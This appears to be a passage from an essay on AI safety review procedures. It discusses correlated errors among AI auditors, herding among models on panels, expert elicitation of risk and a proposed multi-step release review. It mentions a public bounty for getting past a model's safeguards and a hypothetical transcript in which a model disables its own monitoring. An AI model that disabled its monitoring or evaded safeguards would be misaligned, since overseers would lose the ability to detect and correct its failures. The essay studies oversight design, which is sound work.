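Disagreement between models is still worth investigating. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but on 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. A safety team with enough staff to handle the false alarms could have a person check any alarm that only one model raises.

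In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) calculate how shared errors could affect audits. Suppose an AI system misses 10% of the faults in its own work, and so does any AI auditor. If the auditors share components with the system, such as the underlying model, 4.6% of faults would escape them all, however many auditors there were. A single auditor whose misses were unrelated to the system's would let only 1% through. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the 4.6% from Kohli's result and describe it as an upper limit. The 1% is an ideal, since some faults are hard for everyone to find.

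AI developers and regulators could use ordinary, predictable software for the most important checks and give a named person the authority to withhold approval. An auditor that will not disclose which AI models it uses should get a low grade for independence.

### When models see each other's answers

Models can make the same errors without any contact, and a cascade can make this worse if they also see each other's decisions. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024) proved in *Identifying Hate Speech Peddlers in Online Platforms* that rational agents who use language models to interpret private evidence will eventually herd if they act in turn and see only earlier agents' actions. Their remedy is to have each agent publish what it observed until the public belief is strong enough.

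Experiments differ on how readily models copy each other. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven supposed peers. The models adopted it 13.3% of the time, or 16.7% if the peers belonged to the model's own group, even when the groups were as arbitrary as "Blue" and "Green". Asking the models to reason step by step halved the 13.3% rate. People conformed far more often in a comparable 1990 experiment, 32% of the time without groups and 58% when the peers belonged to their own group.

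One correct ally makes it much easier for people to resist a majority, but this did not work for the models. An ally from the majority's group made no difference. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other one, conformity rose to 21.4%. A company that adds a dissenting model to a panel should therefore test whether the dissent changes the other models' answers.

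*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger herding. The researchers ran about 168,000 agents on 13 models. Each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. When agents could see earlier recommendation counts, their collective choices moved about nine times as far from independent judgment as people's had in a similar experiment. Popularity later moved back towards the songs' independent appeal in 15 of 16 human groups, but the models showed no consistent correction. The comparison is rough because the people had listened to the songs.

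The tasks may explain the difference. Soffer's models could often work out the right answer. Hashemi's were judging songs by taste, and a song couldn't gain recommendations unless a model chose to read it. A safety review involves both kinds of work. A model that rechecks a test result can catch a mistake. But when models choose which of thousands of transcripts to read, a few early flags could lead them all to the same transcripts. The company can prevent this by hiding each model's flags until the others have finished.

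*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) reports that a user may be able to manipulate whose view prevails in a group of models by making small changes to the context.

Better models may solve only part of the problem. The more capable models in Hashemi's experiment herded less, but the more accurate models in Kim's study shared more errors.

### Existing proposals for judging AI risk

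Several projects already apply the IDEA protocol, with its two rounds of private estimates, to AI. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts see the hardest hacking task that a hypothetical model can solve. They estimate the chance that a criminal group with access to that model would succeed in developing and deploying malware. Repeating this with harder tasks makes it possible to convert a model's test score into an estimate of risk.

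*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) also uses IDEA, but with the median instead of a simple average, to limit the effect of outliers. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), to model one type of ransomware attack, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of at least two rounds. The process takes weeks or months.

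Language models could do this faster. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests using the Delphi method to estimate the probability of individual claims in a safety case, such as the claim that a company would take a system offline within a day of learning that it was unsafe. The experts could be copies of a language model, because the organiser can adjust how much their answers vary. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) proposes similar panels. But random variation between copies is not independent evidence, because every copy shares the model's blind spots and averaging their answers does not remove them.

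Forecasting panels make predictions that can later be checked against what happens. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but later testing suggested that one already had. The panel thus got useful feedback on that forecast within months, though not on its estimates of epidemic risk.

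Companies also pay outsiders to find flaws. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to get past the safeguards on a demonstration model, and paid a total of $55,000 to the four people who passed all eight levels. Such a bounty rewards people for proving the company wrong, and the company can check each claim immediately. An unclaimed prize is good evidence of safety only if enough skilled people tried to win it.

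Spot checks are another option. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes auditing a sample of research contributions to see whether people understand them. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But an auditor with the same blind spot as the staff could still pass all 17 contributions.

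### A procedure for one release decision

A company could combine several of these ideas. Suppose six reviewers must advise on a new model, and one harm they consider is that it will destroy or leak a customer's data without permission within three months of release.

1. The chair divides the evidence into three packs, such as the company's own tests, an outside tester's results and incident reports from similar models. Two reviewers get each pack.
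2. Each reviewer privately states a probability for every named harm, once before opening her pack and once after reading it. She adds a range and her reasons.
3. The chair circulates the reasons and all the evidence, but not the names or probabilities.
4. The reviewers discuss the evidence, starting with whatever only one pair had seen.
5. Each reviewer privately gives a second set of estimates.
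6. The executives decide. They record both sets of estimates, their own reasons, and every dissent with a reply to it.
7. Somebody outside the panel later scores the estimates on the outcomes that are known, using a proper scoring rule.

Separate packs make the six reviewers' errors less correlated. If the errors of reviewers who read the same pack have a correlation of 0.8, six reviewers who all read one pack provide as much information as 1.2 independent reviewers. If each of three pairs reads a different pack, and the packs are unrelated and of equal quality, the six provide as much information as 3.3 independent reviewers.

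If reviewers give probabilities before and after reading, the chair can see how much each pack changed its readers' estimates. Suppose everyone starts at 10%, and each pack doubles the odds of harm. All six reviewers will then estimate 18%, so their average will also be 18%. But if the packs are independent, together the three multiply the odds by eight, which gives 47%. The chair should treat the two readings of one pack as a single piece of evidence, or she will count it twice. If the discussion works, the second estimates should be close to 47% without her help.

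The costs below are rough guesses for six reviewers and five harms:

| Step | Main cost | Likely shortcut under a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Separate packs | One or two days for someone who knows all the evidence | Everyone reads the same summary |
| First estimates | A day for each reviewer | Reviewers give numbers without reasons |
| Circulating reasons | A few hours | The chair reports only the average |
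| Discussion | Half a day for everyone | The panel discusses only the main result |
| Second estimates | Less than an hour | The chair asks whether anyone objects |
| Recorded decision | A few hours, and documents that a court might later demand | The executives leave dissents unanswered |
| Later scoring | A few hours, months afterwards | Staff have moved on to the next model |

The separate packs will probably fail first, and the loss is easy to overlook because the panel still produces six estimates. Somebody has to prepare the packs before the review can begin, often while test results are still arriving. Such time pressure does occur. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post, quotes the phrase "real time pressure" from Claude Mythos Preview's review of the draft alignment section.

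If a panel has only one day, each reviewer should read a different original source alongside the common summary, then give a sealed estimate with reasons. To keep one-day reviews from becoming routine, a company can set a minimum review time in advance, as *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes for all safety-critical decisions.

### Objections and replies

A sceptic could say that companies release risky models because they want the revenue or fear their rivals, and that lost information has little to do with it. The evidence in the previous section was clearest for competition. If executives would release the model at any risk below 60%, raising the panel's estimate from 18% to 47% would not change their decision. Incentives can also distort the estimates, since reviewers who own shares in the company know which answer is welcome. *The safety failures we are not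 instrumenting* uses the term "fictional human oversight" for reviewers who lack the time, evidence or authority to judge independently.

A better procedure gives a regulator a record of what the reviewers believed and how the executives answered them. That record can make the regulator's power to stop a release more useful, but the procedure can't replace that power. It also helps executives who want to avoid harm but have misread their staff's silence. A company that sets its maximum acceptable risk before seeing the estimates will find it harder to change the limit afterwards.

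Another objection is that formal procedures delay urgent fixes. If the model in use causes one serious incident a month, a ten-day review of its replacement would allow about a third of an incident on average. The review is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than that. A company could release narrow, reversible fixes immediately and review them afterwards. To keep staff from calling every release urgent, it would need to limit this exception to changes that add no new abilities and count how often staff use it.

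The most direct objection to the procedure is that a tally can hide a decisive warning. Suppose six of seven reviewers put the risk of a serious failure at 1%. The seventh says 90%, because she has found a transcript in which the model disabled its own monitoring. The average is 14% and the median is 1%, and executives who see only those figures won't learn about the transcript. The chair therefore circulates reasons and evidence before the reviewers make their second estimates, and the executives should read the dissents as well as the total.

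Giving every reviewer a veto would block too many safe models. If each of ten reviewers independently objected to 5% of safe models by mistake, the panel would block about 40% of them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends tying the power to stop a release to concrete failures the company has named in advance. Under such a rule, the transcript would halt the release until somebody reproduced or explained the behaviour. A reviewer who felt only a general unease could still file a dissent, and the executives would have to answer it.
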